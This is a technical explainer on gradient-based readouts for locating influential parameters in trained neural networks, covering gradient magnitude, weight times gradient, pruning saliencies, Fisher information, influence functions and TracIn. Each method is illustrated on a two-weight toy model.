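# Finding the influential parameters of a trained neural network from the effects of training examples

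## What a training-example readout is, and four meanings of "influential"

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Most parameters are weights, which multiply the signals passing between parts of the network. Training sets the parameters' values. Anyone who has a trained network can read all of these values, but they give almost no clue to which parameters matter when the network recognises a dog or completes a sentence about Paris. One family of methods investigates this using individual training examples, measuring how strongly the network's error on an example depends on each parameter and how far training on that example changes that parameter. A readout is a quantity of this kind that researchers use to judge which parameters matter for a behaviour, or how the network uses them.

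Much of the difficulty comes from the words "matter" and "influential", which the literature uses freely. A network may fail without a parameter that training never changed. Another parameter may currently have no effect but still be a good place to repair a mistake. A readout can be good at finding one kind of parameter and useless for the other, so calling it accurate makes little sense until we specify which kind of influence it is supposed to find.

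### From an example to a set of parameters

An example pairs an input with a desired output, such as a photograph with its label or a question with its answer. The loss is a number that measures how far the network's output is from the desired one, so lower is better. For language models, a common choice is the average cross-entropy of the answer, which rises as the model assigns less probability to the correct words. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026) uses this loss.

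For a fixed example, the loss depends only on the parameters. The derivative of the loss with respect to one parameter is the rate at which the loss changes as that parameter increases very slightly and the others stay fixed. A derivative of −1 means that raising the parameter by 0.01 lowers the loss by about 0.01. The derivatives for all the parameters make up the per-example gradient.

One step of gradient descent, the basic training procedure, subtracts from each parameter its derivative multiplied by a small positive number, the learning rate. In practice a step handles a batch of examples at once. As *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) sets out, the update from one example is minus the learning rate times its gradient, and the updates from all the examples in the batch add up to the step that the network takes. So the per-example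 gradient describes how the loss depends on each parameter now, and it is also the push that the example would give to each parameter next. (Optimisers such as Adam rescale the gradient before applying it, so under them the actual push is somewhat different.)

A readout needs at least one example and a trained model. Some readouts also need checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters saved at intervals during training. TracIn, a method for estimating how much one training example affected the model's loss on another example, multiplies the two examples' gradients together at each checkpoint and adds up the results. People who take over a finished model often don't have its checkpoints, and it is not obvious how much is lost without them. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) looked for mislabelled training examples using only the final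 model's per-example gradients. Its score did about as well as TracIn with checkpoints over 22 image settings, so the final model seems to contain most of the evidence needed to find mislabelled examples.

A readout usually gives one score per parameter. Sorting the scores ranks the parameters, and keeping those above a cutoff gives a set. Researchers often pool the scores over a component, a group of parameters such as a neuron, a layer, or a filter (a small block of weights in an image network that responds to one visual pattern). A readout can also be a single number. *Why Does Train–Validation Separation Emerge?* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for a number that rises as different training examples spread their gradients over different parameters. This number describes how the network uses its parameters but doesn't single out any of them.

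The selection set consists of the examples from which a readout chooses parameters. The held-out set consists of examples used neither to choose the parameters nor to tune the method. Without a held-out set, we can't tell whether parameters chosen from ten photographs matter for the behaviour in general or only for those ten. The term can be confusing because people also use "held out" for data that was not used to train the network. For example, *Where do Models go Wrong?* (Levin, Borgnia and colleagues, 2021) computed gradients on validation photographs, which were new to the network. Those photographs are still the selection set for any filters chosen using the gradients, so a held-out test of those filters requires different photographs.

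### Two weights and one example

A model with two weights can show how the meanings of "influential" differ. Its output is f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the inputs, and its loss is ½(f − y)², where y is the target output. The trained weights are w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 0. The example has inputs (1, 1) and target 3. The model outputs 2, which is 1 too low, so the loss is 0.5.

Sensitivity is how much the loss changes when a parameter changes very slightly. The derivative for each weight is the error, f − y, times that weight's input, which is −1 for both w₁ and w₂, so ranking by gradient size cannot separate them.

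The removal effect is how much behaviour changes when we set a parameter to zero or some other reference value. Setting w₁ to zero drops the output to 0 and raises the loss from 0.5 to 4.5. Setting w₂ to zero changes nothing because it is already zero. The reference value can matter a good deal, since setting w₂ to 0.5 instead lowers the loss to 0.125.

Sensitivity and removal effect can disagree even more than this. If w₁ were 3, the output would be exactly right, so the error and both derivatives would be zero, but setting w₁ to zero would still raise the loss to 4.5. The same thing happens in large networks that have fitted their training data, which is why Levin and colleagues computed their gradients on photographs outside the training set.

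Training contribution is how much of a behaviour is due to the changes that training made to a parameter. It depends on the starting weights as well as the final ones. Suppose w₁ began at 2 and never moved, while w₂ began at 0.5 and training brought it down to 0. A single training example could have caused this. If its inputs were (0, 1) and its wanted output was 0, the derivative would be 0 for w₁ and 0.5 for w₂, and one step at a learning rate of 1 would take w₂ to 0. On the original example, this step lowers the output from 2.5 to 2 and raises the loss from 0.125 to 0.5. The whole change comes from w₂, because training didn't move w₁, even though w₁ produces the entire final output. A different run could have started from (0, 0), moved only w₁, and reached the same final weights, in which case the whole contribution would have come from w₁.

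Lan, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *LCA*, do the same kind of accounting for real networks, dividing each change in the loss among the parameters during training. A parameter gets no credit if it has a gradient but does not move, or if it moves where its gradient is zero. How far a parameter moves is therefore a poor measure of its contribution. Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, trained small language models in pairs that were identical except for one row of text in one early batch. The final weights of a pair were 44% as far apart as those of two runs with different random starting points and data order, yet the loss on new text did not detectably differ. Eight runs per condition could have missed a small difference, but the displacement was large and its effect on the loss was at most small.

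Editability means that changing only the chosen parameters can produce a wanted change in behaviour. Raising either w₁ or w₂ by 1 makes the output 3, so both weights are editable, including the one whose removal does nothing. The better weight to edit depends on which other behaviours somebody wants to keep. On the training example with inputs (0, 1), raising w₂ makes a correct output wrong and raising w₁ has no effect, while on an input of (1, 0) only raising w₁ changes the output.

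This toy was built to produce disagreement, and in networks with billions of parameters the meanings sometimes agree. But even when methods agree on where a network recalls a fact, they may not show where to change it. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compared ways of locating factual recall in LLaDA and Dream, two models that fill in masked words. A gradient-based score and the effect of knocking out layers agreed closely with causal tracing, which restores a layer's internal signals after scrambling the input and records how much of the right answer comes back. Yet the tracing results matched where edits succeeded almost perfectly in LLaDA (a rank correlation of 0.98) and only loosely in Dream (0.33). In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) had tested 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. Once they took account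 of which layer they edited, causal tracing explained only about 0.1% of the variation in edit success.

Chindemi and Grewe (2026), in *The Ups and Downs of Backprop Weights*, similarly distinguish between taking part in a computation, having an identifiable role in it, and being open to change during learning. They object that ordinary training tends to conflate these, because parameters on an active pathway become eligible for updates whether or not they implement the part that went wrong. They are arguing for a different network design more than reporting a finding about existing networks, but the distinction holds without that design.

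In a related sense, "influential" describes training examples. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) uses influence functions to identify the training examples responsible for a prediction. An influence function estimates how the trained parameters would shift if one training example counted slightly more. Since the estimate contains a shift for every parameter, it can also be used to find the parameters that would shift most. These shifts describe how training responds to an example, and it would be a mistake to read them as removal effects.

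### Who wants a readout

People who debug networks want to find the cause of an error. Levin and colleagues profiled each misclassified photograph by the filters to which its loss was unusually sensitive. They found that photographs with similar profiles mostly shared the same confusion, for example between the Great Pyrenees and the kuvasz, two large white dog breeds. These profiles help diagnose an error, but fixing it also requires editable parameters.

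Others want to remove text that a language model has memorised. *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models* (2024) lists copyright and privacy among the reasons for concern. *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering* (2025) reports that earlier work hoped to delete the components holding the text and spare the rest, but adds that removing such neurons often affects other memorised passages too. The components to delete therefore need to have a large removal effect on the unwanted text and a small effect everywhere else.

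For people who study learning itself, training contribution is the natural meaning. Lan and colleagues found that in a typical training step barely more than half of the parameters move in a direction that lowers the loss, a smaller share than a smoothly falling loss curve would suggest. Engineers have narrower needs, such as deciding which weights to store at high precision. *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs* (Datta, Liu and Chhabra, 2026) uses a score that combines each weight with its gradient for this purpose, among other uses. Sensitivity is close to the right meaning here because rounding a weight usually changes it only a little. The same paper introduces importance as sensitivity to perturbation but then demonstrates it by setting parameters to zero, which tests removal. Such shifts between meanings are common and often harmless, but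 they are easy to overlook.

### A test for each meaning

In the two-weight model each meaning has a simple test, and the tests give different results.

| Meaning | Test | Loss after acting on w₁ (0.5 before) | Loss after acting on w₂ (0.5 before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Raise the weight by 0.1 | 0.405 | 0.405 |
| Removal effect | Set the weight to zero | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Training contribution | Return the weight to its starting value | 0.5 | 0.125 |
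| Editability | Change only this weight until the example fits | 0 | 0 |

The test for sensitivity works almost the same way in a large network. We change the chosen parameters slightly and measure the loss again. The change has to be small because the gradient may not predict the effect of a large one.

Measuring removal effects requires ablation. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) describes this as zeroing out a component and measuring the drop in performance to find out whether the network depends on it. The drop means little without a comparison, usually with the drop from removing the same number of randomly chosen parameters.

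Training contribution is harder to test because it concerns how the parameters changed during training. Returning a parameter to its starting value works cleanly in the toy example, where nothing else moved, but in a real network the other parameters adapted to the change as it happened. Freezing a component and retraining has a related problem. When Lan and colleagues froze an image network's first layer, which on balance had been raising the loss, the neighbouring layers began to help less and the network as a whole did no better. A cleaner test is to choose a set of parameters in advance (a planted location), make them the only ones that certain training data can update, and then check whether the readout finds them.

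An editability test changes only the chosen parameters. It then checks for the intended behaviour, including on held-out examples, and for damage to behaviours that should not have changed. It must also try the same edit at other locations, because an edit that succeeds at the location chosen from the readout might have succeeded anywhere.

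## Scores computed from one example's gradient

The simplest scores need only a finished model and an example's gradient. The gradient alone could not distinguish the two weights of the toy model, so most scores combine it with another quantity, such as the weight's value, the curvature of the loss, or the gradients of other examples. Below, θᵢ is a parameter, ℓ is the loss, and gᵢ is the derivative of ℓ with respect to θᵢ.

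### Getting the gradient of a single example

Most parameters of a modern network sit in linear layers, which multiply a list of input numbers by a matrix of weights. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing gradients, works backwards from the loss and finds its derivative with respect to each output of the layer. This derivative is the backpropagated error. The weight in row j and column k multiplies input k and adds the result to output j, so by the chain rule its derivative is

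∂ℓ/∂Wⱼₖ = (error at output j) × (input k).

*Efficient Per-Example Gradient Computations in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) uses this product to recover each example's gradient from numbers that backpropagation already produces. The two-weight model is a linear layer with one output. On the example with inputs (1, 1) and target 3, its error is −1, so the gradient is −1 for each weight.

A language model applies the same weights to every token (a word or part of a word) in a text. The gradient for one text is therefore the sum of error times input over all its tokens (Gray, Tiwari and colleagues, 2024, *Normalization Layer Per-Example Gradients are Sufficient to Predict Gradient Noise Scale*).

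The arithmetic is easy, but storing each example's gradient separately takes a lot of memory. Ordinary training uses only the sum of the gradients over a batch, whereas separate gradients take one full matrix per example for each layer. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 16.8 million weights, so at 4 bytes per number its gradient takes 67 megabytes for one example and over 2 gigabytes for a batch of 32. For a model with 7 billion parameters, a single example's gradient takes 28 gigabytes.

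We can avoid storing many gradients at once by running the examples one at a time and keeping a running total. Goodfellow (2015), in *Efficient Per-Example Gradient Computations*, estimates that this roughly doubles the operations of an ordinary training step, and he notes that it is even slower in practice because the hardware works efficiently only on batches. If we need only the overall size of a layer's gradient, he gives a method that takes much less computation. For a single input vector, the sum of the squared derivatives equals the sum of the squared errors times the sum of the squared inputs, so we never have to build the gradient matrix. The method loses this advantage on texts with many tokens, because it then has to compare every token with every other. Gray and colleagues instead build each example's matrix and measure its size during the backward pass. The number of operations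 then doesn't grow with the length of the text, but the method moves a lot of data when the model is large and the text short. Both methods give one number per layer, which is enough to rank layers, but ranking individual weights requires the whole matrix.

### Gradient magnitude

The plainest score is |gᵢ|, the size of the derivative, which estimates sensitivity almost by definition.

The score fails on examples that the network already fits, as it did when w₁ was 3 and both derivatives were zero. The derivatives of a classifier trained with cross-entropy never quite reach zero, but they come close. The classifier's error at the correct class is the predicted probability minus 1, so the error is −0.001 when that probability is 0.999 and −0.5 when it is 0.5. A small error shrinks all of an example's derivatives together, so the ranking of parameters within that example may stay the same.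 Averaging over a selection set is a bigger problem, because the few examples that the network gets wrong can dominate the score. Choosing examples from outside the training data helps only to the extent that the network does worse on them.

### Weight times gradient

If we treat removing a parameter as a change of −θᵢ, multiplying that change by the slope gives a predicted change in loss of −θᵢgᵢ. This is −2 × (−1) = 2 for w₁ and 0 for w₂, so the score reflects a difference that the gradient does not. Datta and colleagues call this quantity the Weight-Adjusted Gradient and note that it had long appeared as a step in approximations for pruning (deleting weights to make a network smaller).

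The score also has a second meaning, and as a statement about small changes it is exact. Let uᵢ = log |θᵢ|. Raising uᵢ by a small amount ε multiplies θᵢ by about 1 + ε, so θᵢ moves by εθᵢ and the loss changes by εθᵢgᵢ. Hence

∂ℓ/∂uᵢ = θᵢgᵢ.

Weight times gradient is therefore the gradient in log-parameter space, apart from the sign, and it measures sensitivity to relative change. Raising w₁ by 1%, from 2 to 2.02, should lower the loss by about 0.02, and the actual decrease is 0.0198. Datta and colleagues also prove that among all small relative changes of a given overall size, the one that raises the loss fastest is proportional to these scores, with the sign reversed. A weight of zero has no logarithm, but its score is 0 because no percentage change can move it. The score is therefore a poor guide to which weights can be usefully edited. In the two-weight model, w₂ scores 0, although raising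 it to 1 repairs the output.

Removal is a relative change of −100%, which is not small. Removing w₁ raised the loss by 4, twice the estimate. The estimate can even have the wrong sign. Suppose the target were 1.5, so that the output of 2 is slightly too high. The loss is then 0.125 and the derivative for w₁ is 0.5, so the predicted effect of removal is −1. That would take the loss below zero, which is impossible for a squared error. The loss actually rises by 1. The derivative correctly indicates that lowering w₁ a little reduces the loss, but it doesn't show that lowering w₁ to zero overshoots the target.

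Datta and colleagues use their theorem about small relative changes to explain why a language model collapses when they set its extreme-scoring parameters to zero. But the theorem holds only for small changes, so it can't establish that explanation. In their experiments, masking the lowest-scoring parameters also severely damaged the model, although the first-order estimate predicts that removing parameters with negative scores lowers the loss. A large score of either sign may well mark a fragile parameter, but for changes this large, the sign seems unreliable for predicting whether the loss will rise or fall.

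### Adding the curvature

The natural correction is the next term of the Taylor series, which approximates a function by its slope, its curvature and so on. If hᵢᵢ is the second derivative of the loss with respect to θᵢ, then

change in loss from removal ≈ −θᵢgᵢ + ½hᵢᵢθᵢ².

For w₁, the second derivative is the squared input, 1, so the new term adds ½ × 1 × 2² = 2. The total of 4 equals the true change because this loss is quadratic in each weight, so the series has no further terms. The correction also fixes the estimate for the example with target 1.5, where −1 + 2 gives the true increase of 1.

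Le Cun, Denker and Solla (1989), in *Optimal Brain Damage*, kept only the curvature term and called ½hᵢᵢθᵢ² the saliency of a parameter. They assumed that training had reached a minimum of the loss, where the slope is zero, that the loss was nearly quadratic, and that the effects of deleting several parameters add up. Because of the last assumption, they needed a second derivative only for each of their network's roughly 2,600 parameters, and not for each of some 6.5 million pairs. For a linear layer, the second derivative for a weight is the second derivative at the output times the squared input. A backward pass much like the ordinary one can compute it with a similar amount of computation.

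This score works on an example that the network fits, where the gradient fails. With w₁ = 3, the slope term is 0 and the curvature term is 4.5, which is the whole removal effect. But Le Cun and colleagues assumed a minimum of the average loss over the training set, and the loss on a single held-out example usually still has a slope there. On our original example, their saliency is 2, which is half the true effect. Weight times gradient gives the other half.

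In Le Cun and colleagues' digit-recognition network, the summed saliencies predicted the rise in the loss well until about 800 parameters, or 30%, had been deleted. After that, the true loss diverged from the prediction. They attribute this to the neglected interactions between pairs of weights, which matter more as deletions accumulate, and to the higher-order terms, which matter more as the deleted weights get larger. The effect of pairs appears in the two-weight example if both weights are 1.5, which also gives an output of 3. Removing either weight alone raises the loss by 1.125, but removing both raises it by 4.5, twice the sum of the two separate effects.

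Hassibi and Stork (1992), in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, found strong interactions between weights in every problem they studied. Their method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, uses the full matrix H of second derivatives. It scores each weight by θᵢ²/(2[H⁻¹]ᵢᵢ), where [H⁻¹]ᵢᵢ is the weight's diagonal entry in the inverse of H. When it deletes a weight, it adjusts all the others to compensate. In a nine-weight network that computes the XOR of two inputs, Optimal Brain Damage could pick a weight that the network needed to relearn the task, while Optimal Brain Surgeon picked a harmless one every time.

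The compensation changes what the score means. Suppose the two-weight model trains on the original example and on a second one with inputs (0, 1) and target 0. Weights of (3, 0) fit both. Setting w₁ to zero raises the average loss to 2.25, which is the ordinary effect of removing it. If w₂ may then move to 1.5, the average loss is only 1.125, which is the value Optimal Brain Surgeon gives. The loss after compensation is the right measure for making a network smaller. It can be badly misleading about what the present network relies on, because a parameter that carries out the whole computation gets a low score if other parameters could compensate for its removal.

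### Squaring before averaging

A behaviour usually shows up in many examples, so their scores must be combined. Averaging the gradients can hide influential parameters, because gradients of opposite sign cancel. If a second example has the same inputs (1, 1) but a target of 1, the output of 2 is 1 too high, and both derivatives are +1, cancelling the −1s from the original example. The average gradient is then zero, although a small change to either weight alters both losses. Trained networks are normally close to this situation, since at a minimum of the training loss the gradients of all the training examples sum to zero for every parameter. The signed average correctly shows whether a small change would alter the average loss, but finding the parameters on which individual examples depend requires taking magnitudes or squares before averaging.

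Scores can also cancel when we sum them over a component. Payne, Patrick and Fernandez, in *Explaining Model Parameters Using the Product Space*, warn that positive and negative scores within a filter can hide the filter's true effect. If the score is weight times gradient, the signed sum is still the first-order estimate of the effect of removing the whole component at once. Summing magnitudes avoids cancellation, but the result no longer estimates the effect of removing anything in particular.

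The best-known score built from squares is the diagonal of the Fisher information,

Fᵢ = average over inputs x, and over outputs y drawn from the model's own predictions, of (∂ log p(y|x)/∂θᵢ)².

Here p(y|x) is the probability that the model assigns to output y, and y is drawn from the model's predictions rather than taken from the label. To apply the formula to the two-weight model, we can treat its output f as the mean of a normal distribution with variance 1. The squared derivative is then (y − f)² times the squared input, and (y − f)² averages to 1 over the model's own draws. So Fᵢ is the squared input, which is 1 for both weights whatever the target, even when the model fits the example perfectly. The Fisher information measures how sensitive the network's predictions are to a parameter, regardless of the size of the error on a given label.

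Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, used the Fisher information to protect old skills while a network learns new ones. Their method, elastic weight consolidation, adds a penalty of ½λFᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)² for each parameter, where θᵢ* is its value after the old task and λ sets the strength of the penalty. They chose the Fisher information because near a minimum it matches the second derivative of the loss, needs only first derivatives, and is never negative. If λ is 1, moving a parameter to zero gives a penalty of ½Fᵢθᵢ*², which is the Optimal Brain Damage saliency with Fᵢ in place of hᵢᵢ. Fᵢ therefore measures sensitivity to a parameter, and multiplying it by half the squared weight estimates the effect of removing that parameter.

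Kirkpatrick and colleagues also used the Fisher information to examine how a network shares its weights between tasks. They trained on two versions of a digit-recognition task that differed only in a shuffled square of pixels. When the square was small, the two tasks relied on similar weights at every depth. When it covered most of the image, they shared little in the early layers but still relied on similar weights near the output.

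Many implementations use the true label instead of labels drawn from the model, which makes the score the average of the squared per-example gradients. This is usually called the "empirical Fisher", but Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, point out that it does not estimate the Fisher information, since the labels don't come from the model. The two converge only if the model's predictions match the true distribution of the labels and other conditions hold that they consider unlikely in practice. *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (2014) also judges the empirical version considerably less useful as a measure of curvature. The toy model shows why. Using the label brings back the squared error as a factor, so the empirical Fisher vanishes on fitted examples, just as the gradient does.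 At w₁ = 3 it is 0, while the Fisher information is 1.

A cruder version adds up the gradients of a whole batch and then squares the sum, so opposite gradients cancel before they are squared. Two popular software libraries compute it this way. According to van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, this version is probably the most common in work on continual learning. He compared the variants by training an image network on five tasks in a row, with 30 runs for each variant.

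| How elastic weight consolidation computed the Fisher information | Final accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Exactly, for all training examples | 84.9 |
| Exactly, for 500 examples | 84.6 |
| One label per example, drawn from the model | 83.8 |
| The true label (empirical Fisher) | 83.3 |
| The true label, squared after summing batches of 128 | 83.4 |
| No protection | 69.5 |

Van de Ven concludes that exact computation is substantially better, and that using fewer examples is a better way to reduce computation than using a rougher formula. Its lead of 1.6 points over the empirical Fisher is only about 1.6 standard errors if the runs were independent, so it is suggestive rather than decisive. More notably, the crude versions recovered about nine-tenths of the benefit. A score can be good enough for spreading protection over a whole network and still be unfit for ranking individual parameters. On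 an easier set of tasks, all the variants reached nearly the same accuracy, but the batched one needed a λ orders of magnitude larger, so raw values from different implementations are not comparable.

### Averaging the gradient over parameter values

Curvature corrects for a large step using derivatives at the starting point. We can also compute the gradient at several points along the step and average. Integrated gradients does this for inputs, usually to find out which pixels of an image matter for a prediction. For a single weight, with zero as the reference value, the score is

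θᵢ × (average of ∂ℓ/∂θᵢ as the weight goes from 0 to θᵢ).

By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the average derivative of the loss between zero and the weight's value, multiplied by that value, equals the loss with the weight in place minus the loss without it. For w₁, the derivative rises from −3 at zero to −1 at 2 and averages −2. Multiplying this average by the weight's value of 2 gives −4, the removal effect with its sign reversed.

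For one weight, this method takes more computation than a single ablation, which measures the same change in loss directly. It saves computation when all the weights move from zero together, because one series of gradients then gives every parameter a score, and the scores add up to the total change in loss. But a parameter's score isn't the effect of removing that parameter alone. When both weights are 1.5, each scores −2.25, although removing either alone changes the loss by only 1.125. The scores also depend on the path the weights take and on the reference value.

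Payne and colleagues extend integrated gradients to weights differently, by averaging the gradient over a set of examples and over random parameter values within a chosen distance of the trained values. They use no reference value and don't multiply by the size of the weight, so their score is closer to a smoothed sensitivity than to a removal effect. On a quadratic loss the smoothing has no effect, because the derivative for w₁ averages −1 over any range centred on its trained value. In a real network the average can differ from the local gradient, and then the result depends on the chosen distance. Payne and colleagues deliberately include distances large enough to reach gradients far from the trained network, and it isn't obvious that we can learn much about the trained network from them.

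### Comparing an example with others

A parameter that has a large gradient on every example does not help explain a particular mistake. Levin and colleagues found this problem in image networks, where filters in early layers had much larger gradients than those in later layers. They suggest this happens because early filters respond to edges and textures found in most photographs, because early layers have fewer filters, so each does more of the layer's computation, and because an early filter's effects accumulate through the rest of the network.

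Their remedy is to average the gradient magnitudes within each filter and then standardise the result:

(filter's score on this example − its mean over the dataset) / its standard deviation over the dataset.

Suppose one filter has an average score of 10, with a standard deviation of 2, and scores 11 on a certain photograph. Another has an average of 0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.02, and scores 0.2 on the same photograph. Their standardised scores are 0.5 and 5, so standardising reverses their ranking. A standardised score measures how unusual the filter's sensitivity is, and it can be low even if the network would fail on every image without that filter.

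Levin and colleagues found higher standardised scores on misclassified photographs than on correctly classified ones and took this as evidence that salient filters are malfunctioning. But the error multiplies every derivative, so a misclassified photograph should have larger gradients nearly everywhere, including in filters that work properly. A filter's score relative to other filters on the same photograph is better evidence of malfunction than the overall level of the scores.

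A contrast score is more specific because it compares the gradient on target examples, which show the behaviour of interest, with the gradient on control examples, which show what should stay the same. It is mainly a guess at editability, and unlearning methods use it to choose parameters whose change should erase one thing and spare another. The obvious formula, the target gradient minus the control gradient, fails if the network already handles the controls well. For example, the target could be the original example and the control the one with inputs (0, 1) and target output 0. The model gets the control exactly right, so both control gradients are zero and subtracting them changes nothing, even though raising w₂ by 1 would make the model get the control wrong.

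The Fisher information is a better choice for the controls because it doesn't vanish when the network fits them. If we change a parameter by a small amount d, the target loss changes by gᵢd, while the loss on a fitted control rises by about ½Fᵢd². This suggests dividing the size of the target gradient by the sum of the control's Fisher information and a small constant, which avoids division by zero. With a constant of 0.1, w₁ scores 1/0.1 = 10 and w₂ scores 1/1.1, or about 0.9, so w₁ now correctly ranks first. If the control had inputs (1, 0) and target 2 instead, the scores would swap. A contrast score can protect only the behaviours that the controls represent, so the choice of controls matters at least as much as the formula.

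### Rescaling neighbouring layers

Some scores depend on the scale of a network's weights, which can change without changing the function the network computes. Many networks pass the output of one layer through a rectifier, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. If we multiply the weights going into a rectifier by 10 and divide the weights coming out of it by 10, the network still computes the same function.

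Suppose a network has one weight in each of two layers and computes f = b × max(0, ax), with a = 1 and b = 2. On an input of 1 with target 3 it outputs 2, so the error is again −1. Suppose a then changes to 10 and b to 0.2.

| Score | a, before | b, before | a, after | b, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient magnitude | 2 | 1 | 0.2 | 10 |
| Fisher information | 4 | 1 | 0.04 | 100 |
| Weight times gradient (−θᵢgᵢ) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
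| Optimal Brain Damage saliency | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Gradient magnitude and Fisher information both rank a first before the rescaling and b first afterwards, although the true effect of removing either weight is 4 in both versions. Weight times gradient doesn't change, because multiplying a weight by some factor divides its gradient by the same factor. The saliency doesn't change either, because the changes in the squared weight and the second derivative cancel in the same way. Standardised scores also stay the same if the rescaling applies to a whole filter, since the filter's gradient, mean and standard deviation all change by the same factor. Rescaling can change scores that average gradients within a fixed distance of the trained value, because the same distance is a small change for a weight of 10 and a very large one for a weight of 0.2.

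Parameter size matters most when comparing layers. Datta and colleagues note that parameter sizes vary widely across the layers of trained language models, so a ranking of layers by raw gradient may partly reflect those sizes.

The magnitude of the raw gradient reflects how a network would learn. The original and rescaled networks compute the same function, but one step of plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.01 takes the output from 2 to about 2.05 in the original and to about 3.00 in the rescaled one. Gradient magnitude is therefore a reasonable score for predicting which parameters the next update will move, but a poor one for deciding which parameters the current function depends on.

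## Scores that follow an example through training

The scores so far describe a finished network. They don't show how its weights got their values, or which example changed which weight. To find out, we can either estimate the weights training would have produced if one example had counted slightly more, or follow the run step by step and add up the changes the example made to the weights.

### How the trained weights shift when an example counts more

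Influence functions take the first approach. Suppose the trained parameters minimise L, the average loss over n training examples, and we add a small extra weight ε to one example with loss ℓ. Training would then settle at a new minimum, where

∇L + ε∇ℓ = 0.

At the old minimum ∇L was zero. After a small shift in the parameters it is about H times the shift, where H is the Hessian of L, the matrix of second derivatives that Optimal Brain Surgeon also uses. Substituting this and solving for the shift gives

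shift ≈ −εH⁻¹∇ℓ.

Each example already counts for 1/n of the average, so removing one means setting ε to −1/n.

The shift has one entry per parameter, so it shows where in the network the example has an effect. These entries can differ a lot from the example's gradient, because H⁻¹ accounts for how the other examples constrain the parameters. Suppose we train the two-weight model on the three examples below. The best weights are again (2, 0), and the model then misses each target by 1.

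| Inputs | Target | Gradient (w₁, w₂) | Predicted shift on removal | Actual shift on removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 3 | (−1, −1) | (−0.33, −0.33) | (−1, −1) |
| (0, 1) | −1 | (0, 1) | (−0.33, 0.67) | (−1, 2) |
| (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | (0.67, −0.33) | (2, −1) |

The second example has no gradient for w₁, since its first input is zero. Yet removing it moves w₁ from 2 to 1, because w₂ can then rise to 2 and fitting the other two examples lowers w₁. The influence function predicts this movement, getting every direction right but every size too small by a factor of three, because removing one of three examples is a large change. If the training set contained a thousand copies of each example, the estimate for removing a single copy would be within 0.1% of the actual change.

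People who use influence functions to trace a prediction back to its training data usually combine these entries into a single number, −∇ℓ(test)ᵀH⁻¹∇ℓ. They multiply each entry by the derivative of the test loss with respect to the same parameter, then add the products. For instance, giving the second example slightly more weight shifts the parameters in the direction (1, −2). If the test example is the first one, whose gradient is (−1, −1), the products are −1 and 2, which sum to 1. The extra weight therefore raises the test loss, but the sum doesn't show that the shift in w₁ lowers the loss while the shift in w₂ raises it by twice as much.

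The usual way of computing the score also doesn't show which parameters a training example affects. A network with 240,000 parameters has a Hessian, H, with nearly 58 billion entries, so Koh and Liang never build it. Instead, they find H⁻¹ times the test gradient by repeatedly multiplying H by vectors, and each product takes about as long as computing a gradient. One dot product per training example then gives that example's score. Finding which parameters a particular example affects requires repeating the calculation with that example's gradient in place of the test gradient.

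The derivation assumes that training reached a minimum, that H has an inverse and that the reweighting is small. Reweighting one example among millions is a small change, but the other two assumptions are doubtful for deep networks. Training often stops before a minimum, and the loss surface may curve downwards in some directions, in which case the formula no longer describes where training would settle. H may also have no inverse when there are more parameters than the data can determine. If the two-weight model trains only on the original example, any weights that add up to 3 fit perfectly, so the data don't determine how a shift should be divided between them.

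Koh and Liang avoid this problem by replacing the loss near the trained parameters with a bowl-shaped quadratic approximation. This makes the formula usable, but where the real loss is nearly flat, the size of the shift depends on how steep the approximation is. In a simple classifier that meets the assumptions, their predictions closely matched the changes in test loss after they removed examples and retrained. This result supports the summed score more than the individual entries, because errors in the entries could cancel in the sum.

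### Adding up the steps that used an example

TracIn does not require the model to be at a minimum of the training loss, and it does not use a Hessian. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) starts from an idealised run that trains on one example at a time. A training example's ideal score is the total reduction in a test example's loss over all the steps that use that training example. Each step uses only one example, so the scores of all the training examples add up exactly to the reduction in test loss over the whole run.

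Measuring this directly would require choosing the test example before training starts, so in practice TracIn approximates it. For a small learning rate η, a step on example z reduces the loss on test example z′ by about η∇ℓ(z)·∇ℓ(z′). In a batch of b examples, each gets 1/b of its own product. The practical version evaluates the gradients only at saved checkpoints and adds up the results. A dot product is already a sum over parameters, so if we don't add up its terms, parameter i gets the share

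sum over checkpoints of η × gᵢ(z) × gᵢ(z′).

The share is large if the training example pushed the parameter hard while the test loss was sensitive to it.

The earlier training step took w₂ from 0.5 to 0, using the example with inputs (0, 1) and target 0 and a learning rate of 1. At the start of the step, the training example's gradient was (0, 0.5) and the original example's was (−0.5, −0.5). The share of w₁ is 0 and the share of w₂ is −0.25, which predicts a rise in loss of 0.25. The loss actually rose by 0.375, because the slope got steeper as w₂ fell.

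If the only checkpoint comes from after the step, the score is 0, because the model now fits the training example and its gradient is zero. Garima and colleagues found a milder form of this problem in a digit-recognition network. A single checkpoint from the middle of training matched the step-by-step scores better than the last one did, and checkpoints from periods when the loss was falling fast were more useful than evenly spaced ones. Li and colleagues found mislabelled examples using only the final model, but those are probably easier to find because the network often still fits them badly.

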